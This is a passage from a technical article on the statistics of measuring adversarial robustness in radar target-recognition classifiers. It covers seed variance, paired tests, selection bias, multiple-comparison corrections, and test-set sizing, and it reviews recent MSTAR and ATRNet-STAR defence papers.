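| RNA, robust | 75.2% to 76.1% | 70.3% to 72.3% |
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 93.3% to 97.0% | 90.4% to 96.3% |
| Breast cancer, robust | 92.6% to 95.6% | 90.4% to 95.6% |

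Robust accuracy varied about 1.5 to 5 times as much as accuracy in every row. Calzavara and colleagues kept only test sets on which accuracy stayed roughly the same, which explains part of the difference because it limits the spread of accuracy but not of robust accuracy. Luck does not explain all the spread in robust accuracy either. For the ordinary model on the RNA data, robust accuracy did not exceed the original 68.6% on any of the 100 test sets at the largest distance, so moving the cases mostly made them easier to attack.

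The experiment also understates how much the result would vary with a new test set, because the moved cases stay close to the old ones. The diabetes percentages are consistent with a test set of 154 cases. Their range of 7.1 points over 100 versions corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points, while 154 newly drawn cases would give a standard error of 3.8 points. The experiment used tree models on tabular data, so its result is only suggestive for neural networks and radar image chips.

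### What a spread over seeds leaves out

A network's training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. Researchers often train with several seeds and report a result such as 60.1% ± 0.1 over three seeds.

The three networks are tested on the same images, so the ±0.1 does not measure how the score would change with other images. On 500 chips, one chip changes the score by 0.2 points. Scores of 60.0%, 60.0% and 60.2% have a standard deviation of 0.1, while the half-width due to the sampling of chips is 4.3 points. A standard deviation from three runs is also a very rough measure of seed variation. If scores vary normally across seeds, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6.

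To separate the sources, let $z_{isa}$ be 1 if image $i$ passes with the network from seed $s$ in attack run $a$, and 0 otherwise. The attack can have its own randomness, since PGD often starts from a random point within the budget. If the tester averages over $n$ independent images, $S$ seeds and $A$ attack runs, the variance of the result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{IS}^2}{nS} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{nSA}.$$

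Here $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance between easy and hard images, and $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance between better and worse training runs. $\sigma_{IS}^2$ is the remaining variance from images that one network gets right and another gets wrong, and $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance between attack runs on the same image and network. For correlated chips, the effective sample size replaces $n$ in the first term, and the terms with $nS$ may need a similar correction.

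The table applies the formula to a robust accuracy of 60% with one attack run per network. The variances are assumptions, including a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds.

| Source | Assumed variance of one result | 500 chips, 1 seed | 500 chips, 5 seeds | 3,203 chips, 1 seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.17 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Seeds | 0.0004 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Images and seeds together | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
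| Attack randomness | 0.0196 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total, in squared points | | 8.8 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Standard error, in points | | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Of the error sources in the table, an ordinary confidence interval from one network omits only the training seeds, and the spread between seeds omits only the test images. With five seeds and 500 chips, a tester who used only the spread between seeds would estimate a standard error of about 1.0 point, half the true value. On the full MSTAR test set, the seeds would be the largest source of error, and adding chips would not reduce it.

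Whether the margin of error should include seed variation depends on the claim. A buyer assessing one trained network can leave it out, because that network's seed is fixed. A researcher who claims that one training method works better than another needs to train with several seeds.

### A layout that measures each part

To estimate the four variances, the tester trains $S$ networks and runs the attack $A$ times on each of them, always with the same $n$ images. The variance between attack runs on the same image and network, averaged over all such pairs, estimates $\sigma_A^2$. The tester then averages over the attack runs to get $\bar z_{is}$ for each image and network, and calculates three further variances: $V_I$ between the $n$ image averages, $V_S$ between the $S$ network scores, and

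$$V_R = \frac{1}{(n-1)(S-1)}\sum_{i,s}\big(\bar z_{is}-\bar z_{i\cdot}-\bar z_{\cdot s}+\bar z\big)^2,$$

where $\bar z_{i\cdot}$ is the average for an image, $\bar z_{\cdot s}$ the average for a network and $\bar z$ the overall average. The estimates of the other three are then

$$\hat\sigma_S^2 = V_S - \frac{V_R}{n}, \qquad \hat\sigma_I^2 = V_I - \frac{V_R}{S}, \qquad \hat\sigma_{IS}^2 = V_R - \frac{\hat\sigma_A^2}{A}.$$

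A variance estimate can be negative when the true variance is small, and the tester then treats it as zero. The layout needs at least two seeds and two attack runs, but five or more seeds give a much steadier estimate of $\sigma_S^2$.

The final robust accuracy should count only images that survived every attack run, since an image has failed if any run breaks it. If each run has a 30% chance of finding an image's weakness, one run misses it 70% of the time, while all ten runs miss it about 3% of the time. Averaging the runs is appropriate for measuring their randomness, but not for calculating this final figure.

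No one appears to have published a measurement of seed variation for adversarially trained recognition models. The accuracy of Shaya's three networks on new ATRNet-STAR scenes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but this was measured on unaltered chips. The test set had 77,791 chips, so if they are close to independent, chip sampling can explain little of that spread, and most of it probably comes from training.

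*Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) reports on five networks trained on MSTAR and then trained further on chips attacked with a budget of 1/255. Accuracy under attacks of that size reached 70% to 90%, with ResNet18 and A-ConvNet at around 85%. Under PGD at 3/255, resistance almost completely failed. The paper concludes that a network's architecture determines its robustness, but it mentions no repeated training runs, which would show how much accuracy varies with the seed. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 or 2 points, the seed is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap between architectures, but it could explain a gap of a few points.

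Repeating only the second stage of that training would not be enough, because every repeat would start from the same ordinary network and share its peculiarities. Each seed needs its own training run from the beginning.

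## Comparing models and picking the best one

Researchers usually report a model's robust accuracy alongside those of rival models to show which is better. The uncertainty in the difference between two scores is not the same as the uncertainty in either score, and picking the highest score also introduces a bias.

### Overlapping intervals

Suppose model A correctly classifies 300 of 500 chips under attack (60%) and model B correctly classifies 265 of a different 500 (53%). Their 95% normal intervals are 55.7% to 64.3% and 48.6% to 57.4%. Because these overlap, many readers would conclude that the models may be equally good.

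That conclusion is wrong here. The lower end of A's interval and the upper end of B's describe two unlucky draws at once, in opposite directions, which is rarer than either alone. For independent scores the variances add, so

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}.$$

Each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the gap between them has a standard error of 3.1 points, not the 4.4 that adding the two would give. The lead is 7 ± 6.1 points, so its 95% interval excludes zero. When two scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 3.9 standard errors, but a gap of 2.8 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level. Two models may therefore differ significantly even if their intervals overlap, though intervals that don't overlap do show a difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo,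 2026) lists reading overlapping error bars by eye among the common practices that do not show whether the best-scoring model is really best.

### The same images for both models

Most papers test all their models on the same chips, which makes the comparison much more precise. If the test set happens to contain many chips that are hard for every model, two models' scores both fall, but the gap between them depends only on the chips that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

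Suppose that A gets 300 of 500 chips right and B gets 275 of the same 500 right (55%).

| | B correct | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| A wrong | 25 | 175 | 200 |
| Total | 275 | 225 | 500 |

The unpaired formula gives a lead of 5 ± 6.1 points, which includes zero. McNemar's test, from 1947, ignores the 425 chips on which the models agree. If the models were equally good, each of the other 75 chips would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. Write $b$ for the 50 chips that only A gets right and $c$ for the 25 that only B gets right. The test statistic is

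$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{24^2}{75} = 7.7,$$

and any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven between equally good models, is about 0.006.

The formula is an approximation that needs enough disagreements to be accurate, so the software library by Chandrahas switches to exact coin-toss probabilities below 25. If two models disagree on ten chips and the split is eight to two, the exact p-value is 0.11. With five disagreements, even a five-to-zero split gives 0.06, so the test needs at least six to reach the 5% level.

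McNemar's test does not say how large the lead is. For that the tester scores each chip 1 if only A gets it right, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the lead, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{75-1.25}}{500} = 1.7 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval is 5 ± 3.4 points, little more than half as wide as the unpaired one. Miller gives an equivalent form that shows where the gain comes from:

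$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same chip. In the example $r$ is 0.70. He expects some positive correlation even between unrelated models, since hard questions tend to be hard for all of them.

Pairing does not remove the correlation between neighbouring chips. If A beats B on one chip, it will probably also do so on a near-duplicate, and McNemar's test would treat the two results as independent. Miller addresses this by calculating the clustered standard error from the differences between the models instead of from one model's results. With a design effect of 4, the half-width in the example would double to 6.7 points, and the 5-point lead would no longer be significant.

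### The size of gap a test can detect

Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size, and 80% is the customary target. A measured gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, the true gap $\delta$ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For separate images and true accuracies $R_A$ and $R_B$, solving for the number of images per model gives

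$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,[R_A(1-R_A)+R_B(1-R_B)]}{\delta^2}.$$

For 60% against 55%, this is 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 images per model. When the models share the images, the variance in brackets becomes roughly the share of images $\psi$ on which they disagree:

$$n \approx \frac{2.80^2\,\psi}{\delta^2}.$$

If the models disagree on 15% of the images, as in the table above, about 470 images tested on both models are enough. If their errors were unrelated, two models with these accuracies would disagree on 49% of images, and pairing would not help.

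| True scores | Separate images, per model | Shared images, 15% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 120 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 | 470 |
| 60% and 58% | 9,490 | 2,940 |
| 60% and 59% | 37,800 | 11,800 |

All these counts assume independent images. The shared-image formula can also be solved for the smallest gap that an existing test set can reliably detect. At 15% disagreement, this is 4.9 points for 500 chips and 2.2 points for the 2,425 chips of the smaller MSTAR protocol. For a single class of 50 chips, even the largest possible gap, 15 points, would be detected only 78% of the time. A gap that large occurs only if all the disagreements favour the same model.

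When power is low, the gaps that reach significance also tend to be too large. With 100 shared chips and 15% disagreement, a measured gap has to exceed 7.6 points to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, about a quarter of tests will reach significance, and each of those will overstate the gap by at least half. If researchers mostly publish significant gains from small test sets, the literature will therefore contain gains that are too large.

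### The luck of the best model and the worst class

Suppose ten models all have a true robust accuracy of 60% and a researcher tests each on 500 chips. Their scores will differ by chance. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. One standard error here is 2.2 points, so the best model's score will be about 3.4 points too high on average. Its 95% interval does not correct for this, because the interval is calculated as if the researcher had chosen the model before seeing the scores.

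The 3.4 points assume that the models' errors are independent. On shared chips they are not, and a draw of easy chips raises all ten scores without helping any one model to win. Only the part of the error that differs between models can affect the choice. If every pair of models has correlation $r$, the average excess is

$$e_k\,\sqrt{1-r}\;\mathrm{SE}(\hat R),$$

where $e_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ standard normal draws.

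| Equally good models tested | Independent errors | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

If the models differ in true accuracy, the winner's score usually overstates its accuracy by less, because the best model wins more often. Correlation between the models' scores removes only this bias, and the winner's score still has the ordinary sampling error of ±4.3 points from testing on 500 chips. The same errors affect a buyer choosing between bidders.

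The same arithmetic applies in reverse to the weakest class of a single model. Suppose a model is 60% accurate under attack on each of ten vehicle types, and each type has 50 test chips. The standard error of a class score is 6.9 points. On average, the worst class will score about 49%, which is 11 points too low, and the best about 71%. Shared chips don't reduce this error, because each class has its own. A researcher who sees this range of scores and calls the worst class the model's weak spot may therefore be describing noise. Testing the model on new chips of that class would show whether the weakness is real, because the score would rise towards 60% if it were only bad luck.

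The simplest way to avoid bias from picking the best model is to split the chips, choose the winner on one half, and report its score on the other. With only 250 chips for the reported score, the half-width of its confidence interval grows from 4.3 to 6.1 points. The two halves should contain different azimuth sectors, because with near-duplicate chips in both, the luck that helped a model win would also raise its reported score.

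### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten models give 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten are equally good and the tester checks each pair at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is about 60%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each p-value must be below 0.0011. Holm's method is never stricter and often more lenient. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Both methods keep the chance of any false claim at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false claims among all claims, which suits an early search for promising models.

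The lead in the worked table, with a p-value of 0.006, would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction if it were one of 45 comparisons, but it would be if the researchers had named that single comparison in advance. The number of comparisons has to include those that a paper doesn't report. The benchmark that Liu and colleagues published with ATRNet-STAR tests 15 methods in 7 settings, which allows 105 pairwise comparisons in each setting.

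Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusions even with a large test. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs in a published table of nine language models' scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant, although the 1.3-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.02 without the correction. He had only the overall scores and so used an unpaired test, which makes three an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps.

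Arawjo considers corrections such as Bonferroni too strict when the models share test items, because this makes the comparisons strongly dependent. Arawjo instead recommends paired intervals, widened just enough for all of them to hold at once.

### Checkpoints and repeated use of one test set

Selection also happens inside a single training run. Training software saves a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the data, and a researcher can report the copy that scored best on the test images. Picking the best of thirty equally good checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9 would raise the reported score by about 1.4 points on 500 chips.

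Adversarial training makes this choice especially tempting. From about the middle of training, the gap between robustness on the training images and on new images widens, which *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* (2021) describes as robust overfitting. The last checkpoint is then often not the best, so researchers have to choose an earlier one. Shaya chose the checkpoint using a tenth of the training chips and used each test set once, which avoids the bias.

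Wickramasinghe and colleagues do not say whether the images they used to choose a model came from the test set. They removed parts of a network step by step, measuring its robustness after each step on a "small evaluation dataset", and later compared the finished candidates on a validation set. Their description of MSTAR lists only training and test images. If either the evaluation or the validation set came from the test images, the final scores contain some selection bias.

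Small changes can add up to a large bias. Suppose a team tries twenty modifications of a model, none of which helps, and each one randomly redraws whether the model is correct on 4% of 500 chips. If the team keeps a modification whenever the test score rises, the score will climb by roughly 4 points, about as much as it would from picking the best of twenty unrelated models. The team may not notice that it is fitting the test images, because it never trains on them.

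With MSTAR, model selection happens across an entire research field. Shaya notes that it has been the main benchmark for more than 25 years. *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) uses only MSTAR because suitable alternatives are scarce, and it tests on the same 2,425 chips that Wickramasinghe and colleagues used two years later. Researchers keep the designs that did well on these chips and drop the others, and nobody can count the failed attempts.

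Luck in picking the best model probably explains little of the 99% clean accuracies. The standard error at 99% is 0.2 points on 2,425 chips, so the best of a thousand equally good, unrelated models would score only about 0.7 points above its true accuracy. Networks gain far more than that from recognising the ground. The effect can be larger for robust accuracy, where the same calculation at 75% gives 2.8 points, or 0.9 if the models have a correlation of 0.9. Researchers have tested robustness on MSTAR for a much shorter time than clean accuracy, so this luck may not have inflated robust accuracies much yet.

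### The gains claimed in recent defence papers

Arawjo cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. The tables in two radar defence papers from 2026, by Brignac and colleagues and by Wickramasinghe and colleagues, give one percentage per model and attack, with no intervals or paired tests. Neither paper lists which chips each model classified correctly, so others cannot run McNemar's test on the results.

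Readers can still use the totals to calculate the unpaired interval for a gap and how much the models can disagree before a paired test stops being significant. A lead of $g$ chips is significant if the models disagree on fewer than about $(g/1.96)^2$ chips. The table assumes independent chips and uses the count of 550 that fits Brignac and colleagues' percentages.

| Comparison under PGD | Correct chips | Gap, points | Unpaired 95% interval | Paired test significant if disagreement is below |
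|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brignac: ten redrawn views or one | 518 and 453 of 550 | 11.8 | 8.1 to 15.6 | any number |
| Brignac: ten redrawn views or five | 518 and 505 of 550 | 2.4 | −0.6 to 5.4 | 44 chips |
| Wickramasinghe: Two-Stream or Attn-CNN | 2,032 and 1,836 of 2,425 | 8.1 | 5.8 to 10.3 | any number |
| Wickramasinghe: reduced or original Attn-CNN | 1,882 and 1,836 of 2,425 | 1.9 | −0.5 to 4.3 | 550 chips |
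| Wickramasinghe: original or reduced AlexNet | 1,829 and 1,773 of 2,425 | 2.3 | −0.2 to 4.8 | 820 chips |

Brignac and colleagues' defended classifier beats the undefended one by too much for chance to explain, as the Wilson intervals already showed. The gain from using ten redrawn views instead of one also exceeds sampling error, but the gain from using ten instead of five does not, at least judging by the totals. With ten views, the defence classified 521 chips correctly without an attack and 527 under the middle FGSM budget. The attack is unlikely to have improved accuracy, so differences of about a percentage point probably reflect the random choice of views.

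The paper also claims that the defence improves clean accuracy. The defended model scored 94.72% on clean chips, 4.7 points above the undefended model. The unpaired half-width for that difference is 3.1 points, so the gain is probably real for these chips. But randomized smoothing with the lightest noise, the rival defence in the same table, scored 99.45%.

The comparison of the two Attn-CNN versions is more doubtful. Wickramasinghe and colleagues describe the pruned network's 77.61% as "even better than the unpruned version", which scored 75.71%, but the unpaired interval for the difference includes zero. A paired test might well find the gap significant, since that requires the two networks to disagree on fewer than 550 chips, and a network and its pruned copy probably do. If correlation between neighbouring chips gave the differences a design effect of 4, that limit would fall to about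 140 chips. The 77.61% is also the highest score among at least four pruned versions in the paper. The others scored 73.77%, 72.87% and 70.76%, though they were not all pruned by the same amount. The safest reading is that moderate pruning did little harm.

For AlexNet, the researchers claim that pruning causes only a small loss of robustness, so a wide interval weakens their case. They allowed a loss of up to 5% of the original robustness, which is 3.8 points for this network. The measured loss was 2.3 points, but the interval extends to 4.8 points, so the totals cannot show that the loss stayed within the tolerance, although a paired interval might.

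A third paper, *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026), reports in its summary over 90% accuracy on MSTAR against weak perturbations and above 60% against stronger ones. The summary gives no baseline score, test-set size or interval, so readers cannot compare the gain with sampling error.

All of these gaps also come from single training runs, so a difference of a point or two could be due to the seed. Per-image results would be easy to publish, since 2,425 chips need only one column of zeros and ones per model and attack. With two more columns for each chip's azimuth and serial number, readers could also run the clustered test.

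### A ranking that reversed

Two studies have compared SARATR-X and ConvNeXt on ATRNet-STAR's scene split. SARATR-X was pretrained on radar images, while ConvNeXt is a general image network pretrained on photographs. Both studies report clean accuracy.

| Study | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' benchmark, as quoted by Shaya | 16.5% | 19.5% | SARATR-X by 3.0 |
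| Shaya, average of three seeds | 22.8% | 16.8% | ConvNeXt by 6.0 |

Sampling error is not a plausible explanation. With 77,791 test chips, the unpaired standard error of the gap is about 0.2 points if the chips are independent. Clustering makes it larger, but that hardly matters because both studies used the official split, so any advantage the split happens to give one network is present in both.

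Variation between seeds cannot explain the reversal either. In Shaya's runs, each network's scores had a standard deviation of under one point across seeds, while the gap moved by 9 points from one study to the other. Even if the official figures came from single runs, that shift would be more than five standard deviations.

The remaining explanation is the training recipe, meaning the number of passes through the data, the learning rate, the image size, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Shaya reaches the same conclusion and does not read much into the ranking. In that study, both networks trained for 12 passes without any search for better settings, and SARATR-X received chips enlarged from 128 to 224 pixels. The checkpoint rule may also have played a part, because it picked the checkpoint that did best on held-out chips from the training scenes, and a score on those scenes is a poor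 guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. Shaya did not vary these choices one at a time, so nobody knows which of them mattered.

With per-image results, McNemar's test would probably find the leader's advantage highly significant in each study, and the two results would contradict each other. Both could be correct, because the test compares two particular trained networks, not their architectures. A claim about architectures requires equal tuning effort for each one, on data that resemble the test set. For the scene split, that would mean holding out one of the two training scenes for tuning. The only convenient candidate is bare soil, which shows 11 of the 40 vehicle types.

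## How many images, vehicles and campaigns a claim needs

The previous section gave sample sizes for detecting a gap between two models. Buyers also need claims about a single model, for example that its robust accuracy is 60% to within 5 points, or that it is at least 95%. If such a claim is meant to cover vehicles that weren't tested, the tester needs more vehicles and campaigns, and extra images can't replace them.

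### Images for a chosen margin of error

The half-width of the normal interval is $z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the expected robust accuracy and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Setting it equal to the margin $d$ that the tester wants and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

The tester doesn't know $p$ before the test, so the safe choice is 50%, where $p(1-p)$ is largest. For a margin of 5 points, $n = 3.8416 \times 0.25/0.0025 = 384.16$, which rounds up to 385 independent images.

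| Margin, points | Expected 50% | Expected 60% | Expected 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 | 385 | 369 | 139 |
| ±2 | 2,401 | 2,305 | 865 |
| ±1 | 9,604 | 9,220 | 3,458 |

Overestimating a model's accuracy can leave the test set too small. If a tester expects 90% accuracy and collects 139 images, but the model scores 60% under attack, the margin of error is ±8 points instead of the planned ±5.

*Continuous Metrics for Efficient and Effective Testing*, a 2012 talk for military testers by Freeman and Lillard, compares the sample sizes of weapons tests with that of an opinion poll. Gallup surveyed 1,040 adults to get a margin of error of 4 points, and the speakers remarked that weapons testers can't afford that many trials. At 90% confidence and a true rate of 50%, they calculated margins of 26 points for 10 trials and 11.6 points for 50. The same formula gives 3 points for 1,040 independent answers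 at 95% confidence, so Gallup's 4 points probably include a design effect of around 1.7.

### Showing that robust accuracy is at least a given value

A claim of "at least 95%" needs no estimate of the exact rate, and a test with no failures can support it. If the true rate is exactly $R$, the model gets $n$ independent images right in a row with probability $R^n$. When that probability is 5% or less, an unbroken run of successes lets the tester claim a rate of at least $R$ with 95% confidence. For a general confidence level $\gamma$, the condition is

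$$R^n \le 1-\gamma, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln R}.$$

To support a claim of at least 95% robust accuracy at 95% confidence, a model must classify 59 independent images correctly with no errors. A claim of at least 99% requires 299. At this confidence level, the number of images needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate that the tester wants to rule out.

If the plan allows up to $f$ failures, $n$ has to be large enough that a model with the true rate $R$ would rarely fail so few times:

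$$\sum_{j=0}^{f}\binom{n}{j}(1-R)^j R^{\,n-j} \le 1-\gamma.$$

| Failures allowed | Images to show 95% | Images to show 99% | Chance that a model with 99% robust accuracy passes the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 93% |
| 4 | 181 | 913 | 96% |

The last column shows why a test might allow some failures. The 59-image test protects the buyer from a bad model, but it also rejects a model with 99% robust accuracy almost half the time.

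The tester has to choose $f$ before the test starts. If a tester plans for 59 images, sees one failure and then continues to 93, a model with a true rate of exactly 95% has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%. Proper sequential tests set the rules for continuing before testing begins. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) recommends that military testers consider them more often, because on average they need fewer trials than a fixed-size test with the same error rates. The no-failure plan also needs fewer images on average if the tester stops at the first failure. For a model with 90% robust accuracy, the test would then end after about 10 images on average.

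Reliability and confidence are easy to mix up. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army report with software for these calculations, states that showing 95% reliability with 90% confidence takes 29 runs with no failure or 46 with one. Those counts are actually for 90% reliability with 95% confidence. Showing 95% reliability with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failure or 77 with one, and 29 runs with no failure would give only 77% confidence.

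Few current models could pass such a test against a strong attack. The networks that Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested on MSTAR fell well short of 95% accuracy under PGD, so a 95% threshold would suit a weaker attack or clean accuracy. A test with a lower threshold needs a plan that allows for many failures.

### Claims about every class and condition

For a margin of 5 points in each of ten vehicle classes, the tester needs 385 images of each class, or 3,850 in total. Reporting each class separately in three kinds of terrain raises the total to 11,550 images.

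These counts give each interval a 95% chance of containing its true rate. For 95% confidence that all ten class intervals contain their true rates, each interval can have at most a 0.5% chance of missing under the Bonferroni correction. That raises $z$ from 1.96 to 2.81 and the requirement to 788 images per class, or 7,880 in total. With 30 combinations of class and terrain, $z$ is 3.14 and the total is about 29,700 images.

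The tester needs no such correction to claim that every class has a robust accuracy of at least 95%, provided the claim is made only when all ten classes pass the 59-image test. The claim can then be false only if a class below 95% passes, which happens at most 5% of the time, so 590 images are enough to protect the buyer. But a model with 99% robust accuracy in every class would have only a 0.3% chance of passing, because it would need 590 successes in a row. Allowing up to four failures in 181 images of each class raises that chance to 69% and the total to 1,810 images.

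If the tester instead publishes a list of the classes that passed, each entry is a separate claim, so the correction applies and the no-failure test needs 104 images per class.

### The limit set by the number of vehicles

All these counts are for independent images. If the images are correlated, the tester multiplies the count by the design effect. With the illustrative design effect of 4.3 for a 274-chip MSTAR class, a requirement of 385 images becomes about 1,650.

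Those images have to come from several vehicles, because under the same assumptions the chips of one vehicle count as at most 72 independent chips, however many there are. Six vehicles with 274 chips each would count as about 385 independent chips.

The calculation so far assumes that vehicles of one type are equally easy to attack. If they differ, all images of one vehicle share a correlation $\rho$. For $V$ vehicles with $m$ images each, the variance of the measured robust accuracy is

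$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{p(1-p)}{V}\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right].$$

This is the design-effect formula from before, rearranged to separate two parts. More images per vehicle shrink $(1-\rho)/m$ towards zero but leave $\rho$ untouched, so the half-width can't fall below

$$d_{\min} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\rho\,p(1-p)}{V}}.$$

If $p = 60\%$ and $\rho = 0.1$, robust accuracy varies between vehicles of the same type with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.24}$, or 15.5 points. Testing one vehicle leaves an uncertainty of ±30 points about the type, however many images the tester takes. Testing ten reduces it to just under ±10 points, and a margin of ±5 would take at least 37 vehicles.

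Medical researchers know this limit from trials that assign whole clusters of people, such as clinics or villages, to a treatment. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, point out that a trial with a fixed number of clusters may be unable to detect the intended effect, however many people each cluster contains.

Designers of handwriting tests faced a similar choice between more writers and more characters from each writer. For a recogniser with an error rate of about 1%, Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998) calculated in *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* that 10,000 independent characters guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at most 1.25 times the measured one. They suggested collecting 100 characters from each of 100 writers. With that test set, a correlation of 0.01 between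 characters from the same writer would give a design effect of 2 and halve the effective sample size. MSTAR has more than 100 chips per vehicle, but only fourteen vehicles.

### Dividing a budget between vehicles and images

Suppose that adding a vehicle to the test costs $c_V$ and each image of it costs $c_I$. A budget $B$ then pays for $V = B/(c_V+mc_I)$ vehicles. Substituting this into the variance gives

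$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{p(1-p)}{B}\,(c_V+mc_I)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $m$, namely $mc_I\rho$, which grows with $m$, and $c_V(1-\rho)/m$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, so the best number of images per vehicle is

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_V}{c_I}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

The budget has dropped out. A tester with more money should therefore add vehicles and keep the number of images per vehicle the same.

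If a vehicle costs as much as 400 images and $\rho$ is 0.1, then $m^* = \sqrt{400 \times 9} = 60$. The table shows different ways to spend the cost of 4,600 images, again for a robust accuracy of 60%.

| Vehicles | Images of each | Total images | Half-width, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,200 | 4,200 | 30.4 |
| 2 | 1,900 | 3,800 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 520 | 2,600 | 13.7 |
| 8 | 175 | 1,400 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 10.3 |
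| 11 | 18 | 198 | 11.2 |

The largest test set in the table gives the least precise result. Precision changes little near the optimum, so a rough estimate of the costs is good enough. The 60 images should be spaced 6 degrees apart around the vehicle, because bunching them would add correlation between neighbouring chips.

With the same $\rho$, the usual 274 test images per MSTAR vehicle would be the best choice only if a vehicle cost as much as 8,300 images. That may be plausible for a foreign tank, since a radar already flying around it can collect extra images at almost no cost. Where vehicles are easy to hire, as for ATRNet-STAR, a collection with more vehicles of each type and fewer images of each vehicle would support broader claims for the same money.

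### How American defence testers size pass/fail tests

The US defence test community has worked on this problem for decades, because a missile shot or a detection attempt also either succeeds or fails, and each one is usually expensive. The National Research Council found in 1998 that the planning of such tests fell short of the best industrial practice. In an October 2010 memo that Freeman and Lillard reproduce, the head of the Pentagon's operational testing office asked the armed services' test agencies to identify the factors that affect performance, vary them systematically and state the test's power and confidence.

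Its report describes how the Army justified the size of the test for the Longbow Apache helicopter. The Army wanted to detect a hit rate 10 points above that of the older Apache, with a 10% risk of each kind of error. Planners used the arcsine transformation, which replaces a rate $p$ with $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. On this scale the variance of a measured rate is about $1/n$ whatever the true rate is. Two rates that lie $d$ apart on the scale can therefore be told apart with

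$$n = 2\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{d}\right)^2$$

trials per system, where $\alpha$ is the risk of a false claim and $\beta$ the risk of missing a real improvement. For rates of 50% and 60%, $d$ is 0.201, and $n = 2 \times (2.563/0.201)^2$, or about 325 firing opportunities for each helicopter.

A claim that compares one model with a fixed threshold involves only one system, so the factor 2 drops out of the sample-size formula. Suppose a buyer requires robust accuracy above 60%, the model's true rate is 70%, and the tester wants a 5% risk of a false claim and 80% power. The distance $d$ is then 0.210, and the test needs 140 independent images.

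The signal-to-noise method treats the passes and failures as ordinary numbers. The signal is the 10-point difference, and the noise is the standard deviation of one result, $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.49$. Their ratio is 0.204, and $(2.486/0.204)^2$ gives 149 images. The method is simple and works with general software for planning experiments, but the noise depends on the pass rate, so the image count is less accurate when that rate is near 0% or 100%.

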